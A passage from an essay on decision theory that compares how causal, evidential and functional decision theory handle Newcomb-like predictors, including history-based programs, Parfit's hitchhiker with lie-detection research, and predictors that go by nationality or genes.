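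If she has many more games ahead, she should one-box to change later predictions, which is a causal reason that CDT also accepts. A predictor who counts every game will forecast one-boxing only after she has one-boxed 101 times. Each time, she gives up $1,000 and finds an empty box, so she loses $101,000 in total, but a single later game with a full box is worth far more than that. If the predictor counts only the latest 100 games, she needs to one-box only 51 times, and the cost falls to $51,000.

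It may be unclear whether she has replaced her procedure. Perhaps she has always followed the theory that seemed to have the best arguments, and last week she heard a new argument. Then she has used the same procedure for all her choices, and only its inputs have changed. Her old choices would have been different if that procedure had responded differently to the old arguments, but it doesn't follow that they depend on how it responds to the new one. We could at least check whether a computer program's code had been edited, but there is no such record for a person.

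A predictor who goes by history will also be slow to notice a real change in an agent. Casper imagined a mind reader who destroys any agent that uses a particular decision theory, and suggested that an agent could escape by rewriting herself before meeting the mind reader. A commenter pointed out that this works only against someone who reads her current code. A predictor who relies on her past behaviour would still classify her by her old theory, unless they had worked out that she was the kind of agent who rewrites herself.

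### Rock-paper-scissors

Some computer programs play rock-paper-scissors by predicting the opponent's next move from her recent ones. A simple one takes her last two moves, finds what she has usually played after that pair, and plays whatever beats it. Programmers call this an N-gram predictor, after the short sequences it counts.

Suppose the program forecasts the agent's move correctly 60% of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two moves. She then loses 60% of rounds, wins 20% and draws 20%, so at a dollar a round she loses an average of 40 cents per round. A CDT agent who treats the program's next move as independent of her own will always think she can at least break even, because whatever odds she gives to the program playing rock, paper or scissors, at least one of her moves has an expected payoff of zero or more. So she keeps playing. A pragmatic FDT agent would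 compare her actual losses with the results that CDT led her to expect, and would stop if she were allowed to.

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer constructed a one-off problem with a similar lesson, in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor voluntarily accepts a bet that loses money on average.

An agent who knows the rock-paper-scissors program's method and remembers her own moves can calculate what it will play next and beat it every time, whichever decision theory she follows. An agent who can't do the calculation can use a fair die to give each move an equal chance. Her past moves then contain no pattern for the program to use, and she breaks even.

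In this game, we can also say exactly when a record comes from the same problem. Suppose the agent's procedure uses only her last two moves. Whenever she has just played rock twice, the procedure gets the same input, and the program has a record of what the procedure returned for that input before. If the procedure returned something else, the record and the forecast would be different too. But if her procedure uses her last three moves, the program groups together situations that she can tell apart. She can then play differently in each, so her present move could be different without her earlier moves being different.

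### People facing a forecasting program

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice in a version of Newcomb's problem. The program was fictitious. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a later study of the same question, describes the program as working from a previously established database. Twenty-six participants (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

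Shafir and Tversky used a program to rule out the idea that a choice could affect the earlier forecast. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants had one-boxed, but some may have thought that their choice could influence the prediction. Shafir and Tversky held that without such backwards causation there are no grounds for taking one box. They attributed the 26 one-boxers' choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they held a magical belief that they would not endorse.

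FDT's defenders would say that there can be reasons to one-box without any magic, but whether there were any here depends on the database. If the database held only other people's choices, the forecast did not depend on the participant's own decision procedure, and an FDT agent would have taken both boxes. If the program also used her earlier answers to other questions, she faced the unsolved problem of determining which of her outputs vary together.

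Probably few of the participants were reasoning like FDT agents. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies. Most people one-boxed in the first, but most two-boxed in the second, which did more to exclude beliefs about backwards causation. The paper suggests that the more thoroughly an experiment rules out backwards causation, the more likely people are to take both boxes. Ruling it out would not change an FDT agent's choice, because she never thought that her act affected the forecast.

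Some people may also take one box for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In a recent online experiment, 41 of 100 participants one-boxed when the researchers said that an AI system had predicted their choice, and 26 of 100 did so when the researchers said that a random wheel had decided what was in the box. No decision theory recommends giving up a guaranteed dollar when a random wheel has decided the contents. We therefore can't tell how many of Shafir and Tversky's 26 one-boxers, out of 40 participants, were responding to the forecast.

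## A driver who reads faces

Some predictors have no record of the agent's choices and no description of her decision procedure, so they judge her by how she looks and sounds. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known problem of this kind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to the driver. Nobody can make her pay once they arrive, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

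### What to do in the city

A CDT agent who reaches the city keeps her money, since she is already safe and paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent keeps hers too, although she would one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full. In the city, she already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying would be evidence only that she was about to be $1,000 poorer. Both agents can work this out while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

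An FDT agent pays. She supposes that her procedure returned "refuse" for the situation of being safe in the city. In that case she would have expected to refuse, and the driver would probably have caught her lying. If we count being safe with her money as zero, her expected payoffs are:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

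Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with the rescue corresponding to seeing the million. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the extra $1,000 is the vivid detail in Newcomb's problem, while death in the desert is the vivid detail in the driver problem. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. The dollar figures are meant to include any guilt the agent would feel, but readers may find it hard to set aside their own.

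They conclude that we shouldn't rely much on intuitions that change with the framing. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the hitchhiker example as an argument for FDT, since much of the example's appeal comes from the feeling that she should obviously pay. In the city she is certain of the outcome of each act, so paying violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, just as taking the bomb does.

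### How the forecast reaches the driver

The driver can predict what the agent will do without modeling her decision procedure, because the agent makes the forecast herself. In the desert, she works out what she would do in the city. If she expects to break her promise, she is lying when she makes it, and the driver notices the lie in her face or voice and leaves.

Every step from the agent's forecast onwards is ordinary causation, and the driver is much like the scribe who copies down a calculator's answer. The link between the forecast and the agent's later choice is different, because the choice comes too late to cause the forecast. If she forecasts by imagining herself safe in the city and deciding what to do, she runs her decision procedure early. This satisfies even the narrow reading of subjunctive dependence, though the computation happens in her head, not the driver's. If she only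 reasons that she follows CDT and that CDT agents keep the money, she forecasts her choice without running the procedure, and only the broad reading includes this case.

Here *d* is the amount by which returning "pay" raises the agent's chance of a ride. It depends on how accurately the agent predicts her own choice as well as on how accurately the driver detects lies. Suppose the driver is right about lies 99% of the time, and the agent forecasts her own choice correctly 80% of the time, whichever choice it is. If her procedure returns "pay", her chance of a ride is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%. If it returns "refuse", her chance is 20.6%. So *d* is about 0.59, compared with 0.98 for an agent who predicts her own choice perfectly.

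### Where the chain can break

A lie detector compares what someone says with what she believes. Suppose an agent has persuaded herself that she will pay, but changes her mind as soon as she sees the cash machine. She told no lie in the desert, so a driver with a perfect lie detector would still have let her into the car. If she would have believed her promise regardless of what her procedure was going to return, *d* is zero and, under FDT, she should keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agents are smart enough to know what they will do when they arrive.

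A practised liar breaks the chain at a later point. She knows she will refuse, but her face looks the same as it would if she meant to pay. Again *d* is zero and she should refuse. A driver who can't read her may still leave her behind, whatever she intends, so an honest hitchhiker wants the driver to be able to see that she is honest.

Most people can't choose to look fully trustworthy while planning to cheat. Under pragmatic FDT, which is limited to the choices an agent can carry out, an ordinary hitchhiker would aim for something more achievable, such as becoming willing to pay by concentrating on how grateful she is to the driver.

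The agent may also learn something after the driver has read her face. In a comment on Soares's 2014 essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a reader imagined a hitchhiker who arrives in town and hears an argument against paying that had never occurred to her. It seems she can act on the argument without changing how she looked in the desert. The reader added that things aren't quite this simple.

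It is hard to decide which of her outputs the driver read. In the desert she forecast what she would do in the city, where she now has to choose after hearing a clever argument. If she never considered such arguments when she made the forecast, responding differently to this one would not have changed it, so *d* is zero. But if she promised thinking that nothing anyone said would change her mind, her confidence did depend on how she responds to arguments in general, including this one. An agent who knows that she is easily talked out of things will be less sure that she'll pay, and a good driver may notice her doubt.

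### Nervousness and a green box

Other features of a face may help the driver predict whether the agent will pay, even though they don't depend on her decision. Some people look nervous whenever they talk to strangers. If nervous people happen to break their promises more often, a driver who leaves them all behind will be right more often than chance. But a nervous agent who would pay looks just as nervous as she would if she were going to refuse.

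In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives a similar example with boxes. The predictor paints the transparent box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick that box up. This lets her predict two-boxing fairly well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill concludes that FDT would treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend two-boxing. He regards this as a problem for the theory, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

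If the predictor looks only at the agent's taste in colours, FDT's advice seems right. An agent whose procedure resisted the green box would find the opaque box empty anyway, so she would leave with nothing. An EDT agent who knows the method would also take both boxes, since she knows her favourite colour and can work out the forecast from it. But if the predictor is also right about the few people who resist, the predictor must be noticing something else, perhaps how firmly each person sticks to her plans, and that may well depend on the agent's procedure.

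A driver's impression of a face usually mixes both sorts of cue. Suppose that half the time she goes by general nervousness and judges 80% of people correctly, and the other half she goes by signs of lying and judges 99% correctly. Her overall accuracy is 89.5%. Only the signs of lying depend on the agent's procedure, so *d* is 0.49. It would be 0.79 if all of her accuracy came from reading people's decisions, with equal error rates.

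An agent who knows how she generally comes across can be more exact. If she looks calm, this driver rescues her 99.5% of the time when she would pay and 50.5% of the time when she would refuse. If she looks nervous, the figures are 49.5% and 0.5%. In both cases *d* is 0.49, but the calm agent has a weaker reason to pay because she would often be rescued even if she refused. She should pay only if the ride is worth more than about twice the payment, while the nervous agent should pay if it is worth about 1% more.

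### How well people detect lies

People are much worse at this than Parfit's driver. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

In these studies, described in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), participants, usually college students, tell the truth or lie about their opinions or events they have seen. Other people watch the recordings and judge who is lying. Accuracy varies little between settings, and judges hardly differ in ability. Bond and DePaulo looked for exceptional judges in an analysis reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the best score guessing would have produced among so many people, and experienced judges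 did no better than inexperienced ones.

To see what this means for the hitchhiker, let *t* be the chance that the driver rescues her if her procedure returns "pay". An FDT agent pays if

*d* × value of the ride > *t* × payment

The payment is multiplied by *t* because she owes nothing if the driver leaves without her, so the ride must be worth more than *t*/*d* times the payment. A one-boxer, by contrast, gives up the $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is full. The table assumes that the driver rescues everyone she judges to be honest.

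| Driver and agent | Chance of rescue if she would pay | Chance of rescue if she would refuse | *d* | The ride must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate driver, agent knows what she will do | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 1.01 times the payment |
| 99% accurate driver, agent forecasts herself with 80% accuracy | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0.588 | 1.35 times |
| 54% accurate driver with equal error rates, agent knows what she will do | 54% | 46% | 0.08 | 6.75 times |
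| Bond and DePaulo's average judge, agent knows what she will do | 61% | 53% | 0.08 | 7.6 times |
| Bond and DePaulo's average judge, agent forecasts herself with 80% accuracy | 59.4% | 54.6% | 0.048 | 12.4 times |

With the usual figures, the ride is worth 1,000 times the payment, so an FDT agent should pay even a driver who is a very ordinary judge of character. If the ride is a lift across town worth only $20 to her and the driver asks for $5, she should promise to pay and then keep the money, assuming, as before, that we have already counted guilt and reputation.

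The laboratory result, though weak, may be good evidence of the right kind of dependence. When the researchers decide who will lie, nervous people are as likely as anyone else to be telling the truth, so general nervousness can't explain why more truths than lies pass as honest. On the road, people decide for themselves whether to lie. If nervous people cheat more often, a driver could be right more than 54% of the time without any increase in *d*.

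People's ideas about lying probably make them worse at detecting it. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* finds that judges strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A driver who shares these ideas may leave behind a shy or confused person who would have paid. The paper tests two explanations for people's poor performance, that judges rely on the wrong cues and that there are few good ones. The difference matters for the hitchhiker because a driver could learn to use better cues, but training would not help if lying hardly showed.

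The driver also wants to predict what the agent will do, which is slightly different from catching a lie. In a 1993 study closer to her task, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked people to forecast whether partners they had just talked to would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The forecasts were better than chance, but this result is harder to turn into a value for *d*. Friendly people may cooperate more often, and someone who recognises friendliness will then forecast well, even if a friendly person who was about to defect would have looked the same. To measure *d*, researchers would have to change what a given person was going to do and see whether the forecast changed too.

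### Everyday predictions

Soares argues that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem. People form first impressions almost instantly, sometimes before anyone has spoken, and they read facial expressions that others can't control. They use what they learn to decide whom to hire or live with. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he tailored his pitch to what he expected each of them to like. He accepts that con men often seem trustworthy and that honest people can seem shifty if they are shy, but he thinks a partial correlation is still enough to cause trouble for CDT.

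His clearest example is a job interview. A candidate's manner at the start is either shy or confident, and during the interview she acts either timidly or boldly. The job is worth $100,000, and being laughed at costs her $10.

| | Shy manner | Confident manner |
|---|---|---|
| Acts timidly | $0 | $100,000 |
| Acts boldly | −$10 | $100,000 |

A CDT candidate acts timidly because, once the interview has begun, acting boldly can't improve on acting timidly and may cost her $10. But a candidate who knows she will be timid comes in looking shy and is turned down, while one who knows she will be bold looks confident and gets the job. As in the desert, the agent's prediction of her own behavior shows in her manner. The payoffs are so unequal that FDT recommends boldness even if *d* is only 1 in 10,000.

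One commenter objected that information leaks out in the smoking lesion problem too. To get the result he wants, Soares has to show that the signals would change if the person's disposition changed. His definition does require, in parentheses, that someone who was going to act differently would have leaked different information. He stipulates that this is true in his interview example, but whether it is true of everyday first impressions is an empirical question, and he doesn't offer measurements.

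Pragmatic FDT seems to give the opposite advice. Against a perceptive person with good instincts about who will one-box, a pragmatic agent usually takes both boxes, and the person usually predicts this correctly. The agent's decision and the prediction are connected, but gut instinct is limited. The agent would like to convey that she will one-box if the other person is sharp enough to see it, and two-box otherwise. People who know each other well might be able to communicate something this complicated, but strangers can rarely do it with a look.

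Human inaccuracy alone doesn't justify this advice. If the perceptive person is no better than the average judge in a laboratory, *d* is about 0.08, and one-boxing for the usual $1 million is worth $79,000 more than two-boxing. Two-boxing would be better only if the prize were below $12,500. Even an agent who doubts that the person can read her at all should one-box for $1 million if she thinks the probability that *d* is 0.08 is above 1.25%.

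The disagreement seems to come mostly from what each side assumes when the evidence is poor. Soares starts from the fact that people constantly give themselves away, and he thinks CDT is wrong to ignore this. A pragmatic agent defaults to CDT unless she can validate a connection, and she can seldom validate one with another person's gut instinct. If she may act on a doubtful connection, two-boxing is hard to defend for the standard prize but much easier for the small stakes of most social life. Soares himself accepts that in many everyday situations, what other people know about us doesn't affect our payoffs enough to matter.

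### Being the sort of person who pays

Another commenter on Soares's essay doubted that any of this required a new decision theory, and suggested that an agent may only need a better understanding of dispositions and reputations. MacAskill develops a similar idea, which he calls global CDT. Ordinary CDT judges acts by their expected effects, and global CDT judges characters and dispositions that way too. It says the hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, because drivers can see this about her and it causes them to rescue her. Once she is in the city, the right act is still to keep the money. According to MacAskill, someone who pays acts irrationally, but from a disposition that it is rational to have.

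A global CDT agent therefore wants to have the same character as an FDT agent, but she may find it hard to keep. If she does whatever she judges right once she is in the city, she will refuse to pay, and she will have known this in the desert. She needs a disposition strong enough to override her own judgment about the act, such as a habit of keeping promises without calculating the consequences. MacAskill recommends habits of roughly this kind. Soares similarly says of the interview that a CDT candidate who knew what was coming would commit herself to acting boldly, but would have to rely on something other than causal reasoning in the room.

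The two approaches differ most for an agent who has never thought about such cases before the driver pulls up. Under global CDT, she ought to have become a person who keeps promises, but she has perhaps a minute left to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on advance commitments because they require foresight and can use up resources. An FDT agent needs no such preparation, because she expects to conclude in the city that she should pay and can therefore promise it honestly.

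## A predictor who goes by nationality or a gene

The driver in the desert at least looks at the hitchhiker. Another predictor might never meet the agent and know only one fact about her, such as her nationality or whether she carries a certain gene. To predict her choice from that fact, the predictor needs a base rate, which is how often people with that nationality or gene take one box.

### MacAskill's Scots

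In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor may know only whether an agent is Scottish or English. Such a predictor doesn't run the agent's decision procedure or anything like it. MacAskill says that on the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should treat the match between her choice and the prediction as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. He thinks the vast majority of ways to predict a choice are like this. If he is right, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT.

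MacAskill considers three replies FDT's defenders might give. They might say that a predictor need only run an algorithm similar to the agent's, but this predictor doesn't run one. They might insist that the forecast subjunctively depends on her choice anyway. He answers that nobody can check such a claim without an account of dependence, which makes FDT less a theory than "a promissory note". Or they might accept that the agent should two-box, as Demski suggested to him.

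MacAskill probably overestimates how many methods of prediction are like this. His other examples are a record of the agent's past choices and the green box, and forecasts based on either can depend on her decision procedure. Nationality is a much clearer example, because nothing the agent decides about boxes affects where she comes from.

### What the theories recommend

Suppose half the players are Scottish and half English. Ninety per cent of the Scots and 10% of the English one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box for Scots only. She is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so she meets Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for both.

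Take an agent who has lost her memory and thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English. Under EDT, she treats her choice as evidence about her nationality. If she one-boxes, the probability that she is Scottish is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and if she two-boxes it is 0.1. Her expected payoffs are then:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

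An FDT agent supposes that her procedure returns each answer in turn. Her nationality doesn't depend on what it returns, so the probability that she is Scottish stays at 0.5:

One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

The EDT agent one-boxes and the FDT agent two-boxes. A CDT agent gets the same figures as the FDT agent, since her act doesn't cause her nationality.

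The next table compares this predictor with one who models each person individually and is also right 90% of the time.

| Average payoff | Predictor goes by nationality | Predictor models each person |
|---|---|---|
| Scots who one-box | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Scots who two-box | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |
| English people who one-box | $0 | $900,000 |
| English people who two-box | $1,000 | $101,000 |
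| All one-boxers | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| All two-boxers | $101,000 | $101,000 |

Overall, one-boxers do far better than two-boxers, and by the same amount with either predictor. But when the predictor goes by nationality, two-boxers do better among the Scots and also among the English. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are Scottish. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

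Yudkowsky sets out the causal theorists' dominance argument for two-boxing in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An FDT agent rejects that argument when the predictor models her, but accepts it when the predictor goes only by her being Scottish, because her nationality doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns.

The two predictors have the same overall record, but the one who goes by nationality is wrong about every Scot who two-boxes, while the one who models people is right about 90% of them. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable because she has an accurate model of the agent. It compares this to predicting a calculator's answers, which seems to require knowing what function the calculator computes. People are easier to predict than that comparison suggests, since knowing their nationality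 is enough for 90% accuracy here. The assumption is more plausible for a predictor who is also right about the exceptions, though she might only be using smaller groups, such as people from one town.

### Screening off and the tickle defence

If agents know their nationality, as most people do, and know how the predictor works, a Scottish agent can be sure that the opaque box is full and an English agent can be sure that it is empty. Choosing one box would give neither of them further evidence about the contents, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

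In statistical terms, nationality screens off her act from the contents of the box, which means that once we know her nationality, learning her act doesn't change the probability that the box is full. That probability is 1 for a Scot and 0 for an English person, whichever act we add to the evidence. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, writes this kind of independence as Cr(*S*/*A*) = Cr(*S*), meaning that the agent's credence in a state of the world *S* is the same whether or not she supposes that she does *A*. EDT then uses the same probabilities as CDT.

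However, an EDT agent has to be very sure of her nationality before she two-boxes. If she is 99% certain that she is Scottish, she still one-boxes, with an expected gain of about $81,000, because two-boxing would raise the probability that she is English from 1% to 8%. She switches to two-boxing only when her doubt falls below about 1 in 8,900. An EDT agent with no idea of her nationality would pay not to find out. If she looks at her passport, she will take both boxes whatever it shows, which is worth $501,000 on average, whereas one-boxing without looking is worth $900,000 by her reckoning. She would therefore pay up to $399,000 to avoid looking. An FDT agent would pay nothing, since she takes both boxes either way.

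Eells's tickle defence of EDT relies on the same kind of screening off, but the agent doesn't need to know the underlying cause. Suppose nationality affects people's choices only by giving them a feeling. Ninety per cent of Scots and 10% of the English feel drawn to the single box, and people usually do what they feel drawn to do. An agent who notices this feeling in herself should think it 90% likely that she is Scottish. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about her nationality, because Scots and English people who have the feeling are equally likely to act on it. She expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $901,000 from two-boxing. If she notices no such feeling, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes both boxes in either case.

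The defence works only if she can detect whatever connects nationality to choice. If Scots and English people feel the same but weigh arguments differently, she may have no evidence of her nationality until she reaches a decision. She would also have to consider whether the statistics apply to her. If other people one-box out of custom but she decides by working through Bayes' theorem, her choice may reveal little about where she comes from.

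If a predictor simulates the agent, a feeling would not usually screen off her choice from the forecast. The simulation has the feeling too, and then acts on it or resists it, as the agent will. Her choice would tell her nothing more about the forecast only if she already knew what the simulation finally did.

### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

Demski questions whether FDT's defenders should want to one-box against a predictor whose methods are as weak as those of MacAskill's predictor. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, where the forecast depends on what her procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be functional without being evidential, since they one-box even when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Demski argues that there should therefore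 also be evidential problems that are not functional, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to two-box in those.

| Predictor and what the agent knows | Evidential? | Functional? | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the agent, opaque box | Yes | Yes | One-box | One-box |
| Models the agent, who can see the million | No | Yes | Two-box | One-box |
| Goes by nationality, agent doesn't know hers | Yes | No | One-box | Two-box |
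| Goes by nationality, agent knows hers | No | No | Two-box | Two-box |

CDT recommends two-boxing in all four rows. MacAskill's example belongs in the third or fourth row, depending on whether the agent knows her nationality, and he doesn't say whether she does.

Other defenders of FDT also accept two-boxing here. By Vaniver's test, the agent can't control her nationality, so she should take the extra $1,000 whichever nationality the predictor rewards. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) gives the same verdict because the forecast and the decision don't depend on the same function. Pragmatic FDT recommends two-boxing when nationality is fixed, because the agent can't map her choice onto it. If the predictor naively judged nationality by accent, an English agent might do better by faking a Scottish one before the forecast. Her reason would be an ordinary causal one, and she could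 still take both boxes afterwards.

### Whether the predictor's method should matter

MacAskill anticipated this reply and thinks it removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes its predictions. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that the original motivation is irrelevant and that it only matters whether FDT gets each problem right. This answer is insufficient because two-boxers say that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right, so FDT's defenders need a reason for one-boxing that doesn't assume FDT.

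One common reason for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. They also end up richer when the predictor goes by nationality, averaging $900,000 against $101,000 for two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare theories by how much money their followers make, so MacAskill's objection is fair if they mean averages over everyone who plays. To reach their own verdict, they have to compare what the same person would get if her procedure returned one answer or the other. A Scot who follows FDT leaves with $1,001,000, and one who always one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000. Making that comparison requires knowing something about how the predictor works.

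On the other hand, it would be odd to one-box whatever the method. An English agent who knew how the forecast was made would know that the opaque box was empty, so she would give up $1,000 for nothing by one-boxing. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that some English people leave with $1,000 and a few leave with nothing, but none leave with a million. EDT doesn't recommend one-boxing to her either. Many people who favour one box in the standard problem probably imagine a predictor who knows how they personally think. They can consistently switch to two-boxing on learning that the predictor used only their nationality.

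FDT also has a motivation that has always depended on the predictor's method. A CDT agent would sign the one-boxing contract before a modelling predictor made her forecast, and a robot programmed with CDT would rewrite its own code for the same reason. Another commenter on MacAskill's post traced FDT to this thought about robots. But neither would do so before a forecast based on nationality, because the contract would cost $1,000 without changing what the predictor put in the boxes. By this test, nationality resembles the smoking lesion, and someone persuaded by the argument about contracts should expect FDT's recommendation to take both boxes.

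MacAskill's complaint about the promissory note is harder to answer. Demski replies that CDT relies on one too. *Timeless Decision Theory* had already observed that CDT takes a problem's causal structure as given, without explaining how an agent learns it. Demski concedes that a method for learning causal structure may seem much more achievable, but he isn't sure that it is. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation's moves than to learn that the two run on separate computers and can't affect each other. This is a fair point about exact copies, but it helps less with groups of people who reason only partly alike.

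### A gene for two-boxing

Genes raise the same issue as nationality, except that people seldom know which ones they carry. Suppose a gene has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing, and the predictor fills the opaque box only for people without it. A pragmatic FDT agent can't map her decision onto the gene, because the gene doesn't vary with what she decides, so she takes both boxes and hopes she doesn't have it.

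The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that FDT gives this verdict but uses the gene to argue that FDT's defenders can't explain why. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) considers an apparently obvious way to define dependence, in which the agent imagines learning that her own procedure one-boxes and asks what she would then expect to find in the box. She would conclude that she probably lacked the gene and that the box was full. Under this definition, FDT would recommend one-boxing and become a version of EDT that judges choices by the agent's beliefs before she had any evidence.

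In the example of the Scots, if the agent who has lost her memory learned that her procedure one-boxes, the probability that she was Scottish would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The FDT calculation is correct only if she keeps that probability at 0.5 when she merely supposes that her procedure one-boxes. She can do this in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, provided that any arrow between the two runs from nationality to procedure. The critic argues that someone must first decide which way the arrows run, and that conditional probabilities alone won't settle it.

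Bentham's Bulldog also imagines two predictors who always make the same forecast. The opaque box may contain $3,000, and the transparent box contains $1,000 as usual. One predictor checks for the gene. The other simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and errs in exactly the cases where the agent's gene and choice don't match. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends two-boxing against the one who checks the gene and one-boxing against the one who runs the simulation. This violates a principle he finds very obvious, which he calls Equivalent Predictions: if two methods always give the same forecasts, it shouldn't matter to the agent which one the predictor used.

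One reader disputed the claim about FDT. If the simulation errs whenever a person's choice departs from her gene, then the simulated person always follows the gene. The simulation of an agent without the gene one-boxes even if the agent herself takes both boxes. So the simulation's choice doesn't depend on what her procedure returns, *d* is zero, and FDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors. This seems the more natural reading of the example, because a simulation that fails only for people who choose against their genes is apparently using the gene to produce its answer rather than reproducing their reasoning.

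Bentham's Bulldog could specify instead that the simulation does reproduce the agent's reasoning, and that its agreement with the gene is only a fact about the people who have played so far. FDT would then treat the two predictors differently, but the principle is no longer obvious. Suppose a woman switches on a lamp at seven every evening, and a timer switches on a second lamp at the same time. The two lamps have always been lit at the same times. If she wants a room dark tonight, she needs to know which lamp is in that room, because leaving her switch off will keep only the first lamp dark.

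He supports the principle by imagining a race in which both predictors send a signal and the first to arrive determines what goes into the box. Since the signals always match, he says, it can't matter which arrives first. The order doesn't affect what is actually in the box, but an FDT agent asks what would be in the box if her procedure returned something else, and on this reading the signals would then differ. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle easily, because a CDT agent two-boxes against both predictors and an EDT agent who doesn't know her genes one-boxes against both. The principle is therefore a poor neutral test of FDT, which differs from EDT in treating some equally strong correlations differently.

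### Dependence through a shared group

Bentham's Bulldog gives another example of a forecast that merely correlates with the agent's choice: the predictor checks whether she had a professor who two-boxed. This case is less clear than nationality. If the professor taught her how to reason about such problems, they may be running much the same procedure. If the agent's procedure returned something different, the professor's choice might then have been different too, and so might the forecast.

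Demski thinks something similar can happen with nationality. He imagines a Scottish agent who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that she and 10% of other Scots read as children. If she one-boxed, those Scots might well one-box too. He adds that this connection is much weaker than a simulation's, and that a change of 10% may not be enough to alter the forecast.

Whether the dependence is enough to favor one-boxing depends on how the predictor uses the base rate. Suppose that the readers of the fairy tale, including the agent, are exactly the 10% of Scots who two-box. If their shared procedure returned "one-box", every Scot would one-box. A predictor who forecasts one-boxing with a probability equal to the Scottish one-boxing rate would then fill the agent's box with probability 100% instead of 90%. So *d* is 0.10, which is easily enough to favor one-boxing with the usual prize.

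| How the predictor treats a Scot | Chance of a full box if the procedure returns "one-box" | Chance if it returns "two-box" | *d* | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fills the box | 100% | 100% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Fills it with a probability equal to the Scottish rate | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | $1,000,000 | $901,000 |
| Fills it if most Scots one-box | 100% | 100% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
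| Fills it if most Scots one-box, when only 45% do so apart from the agent's group | 100% | 0% | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With the proportional predictor, *d* equals the share of Scots whose choices vary with the agent's. If the prize is a million dollars, she should one-box when that share is above 1 in 1,000, or about 5,500 of Scotland's roughly 5.5 million people.

A predictor who goes by the majority usually makes the same forecast whatever the agent's group does. Her group is 10% of the population, so it changes the forecast only if the one-boxers among the remaining Scots make up between 40% and 50% of the population. If she knows that they make up 90%, she should take both boxes. If she thinks every share from 0% to 90% is equally likely, there is an 11% chance that her group is decisive, so *d* is 0.11 and she should take one box. So even when the predictor goes by the majority,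 an FDT agent needs to be very confident about how her compatriots are divided before she two-boxes for the usual prize.

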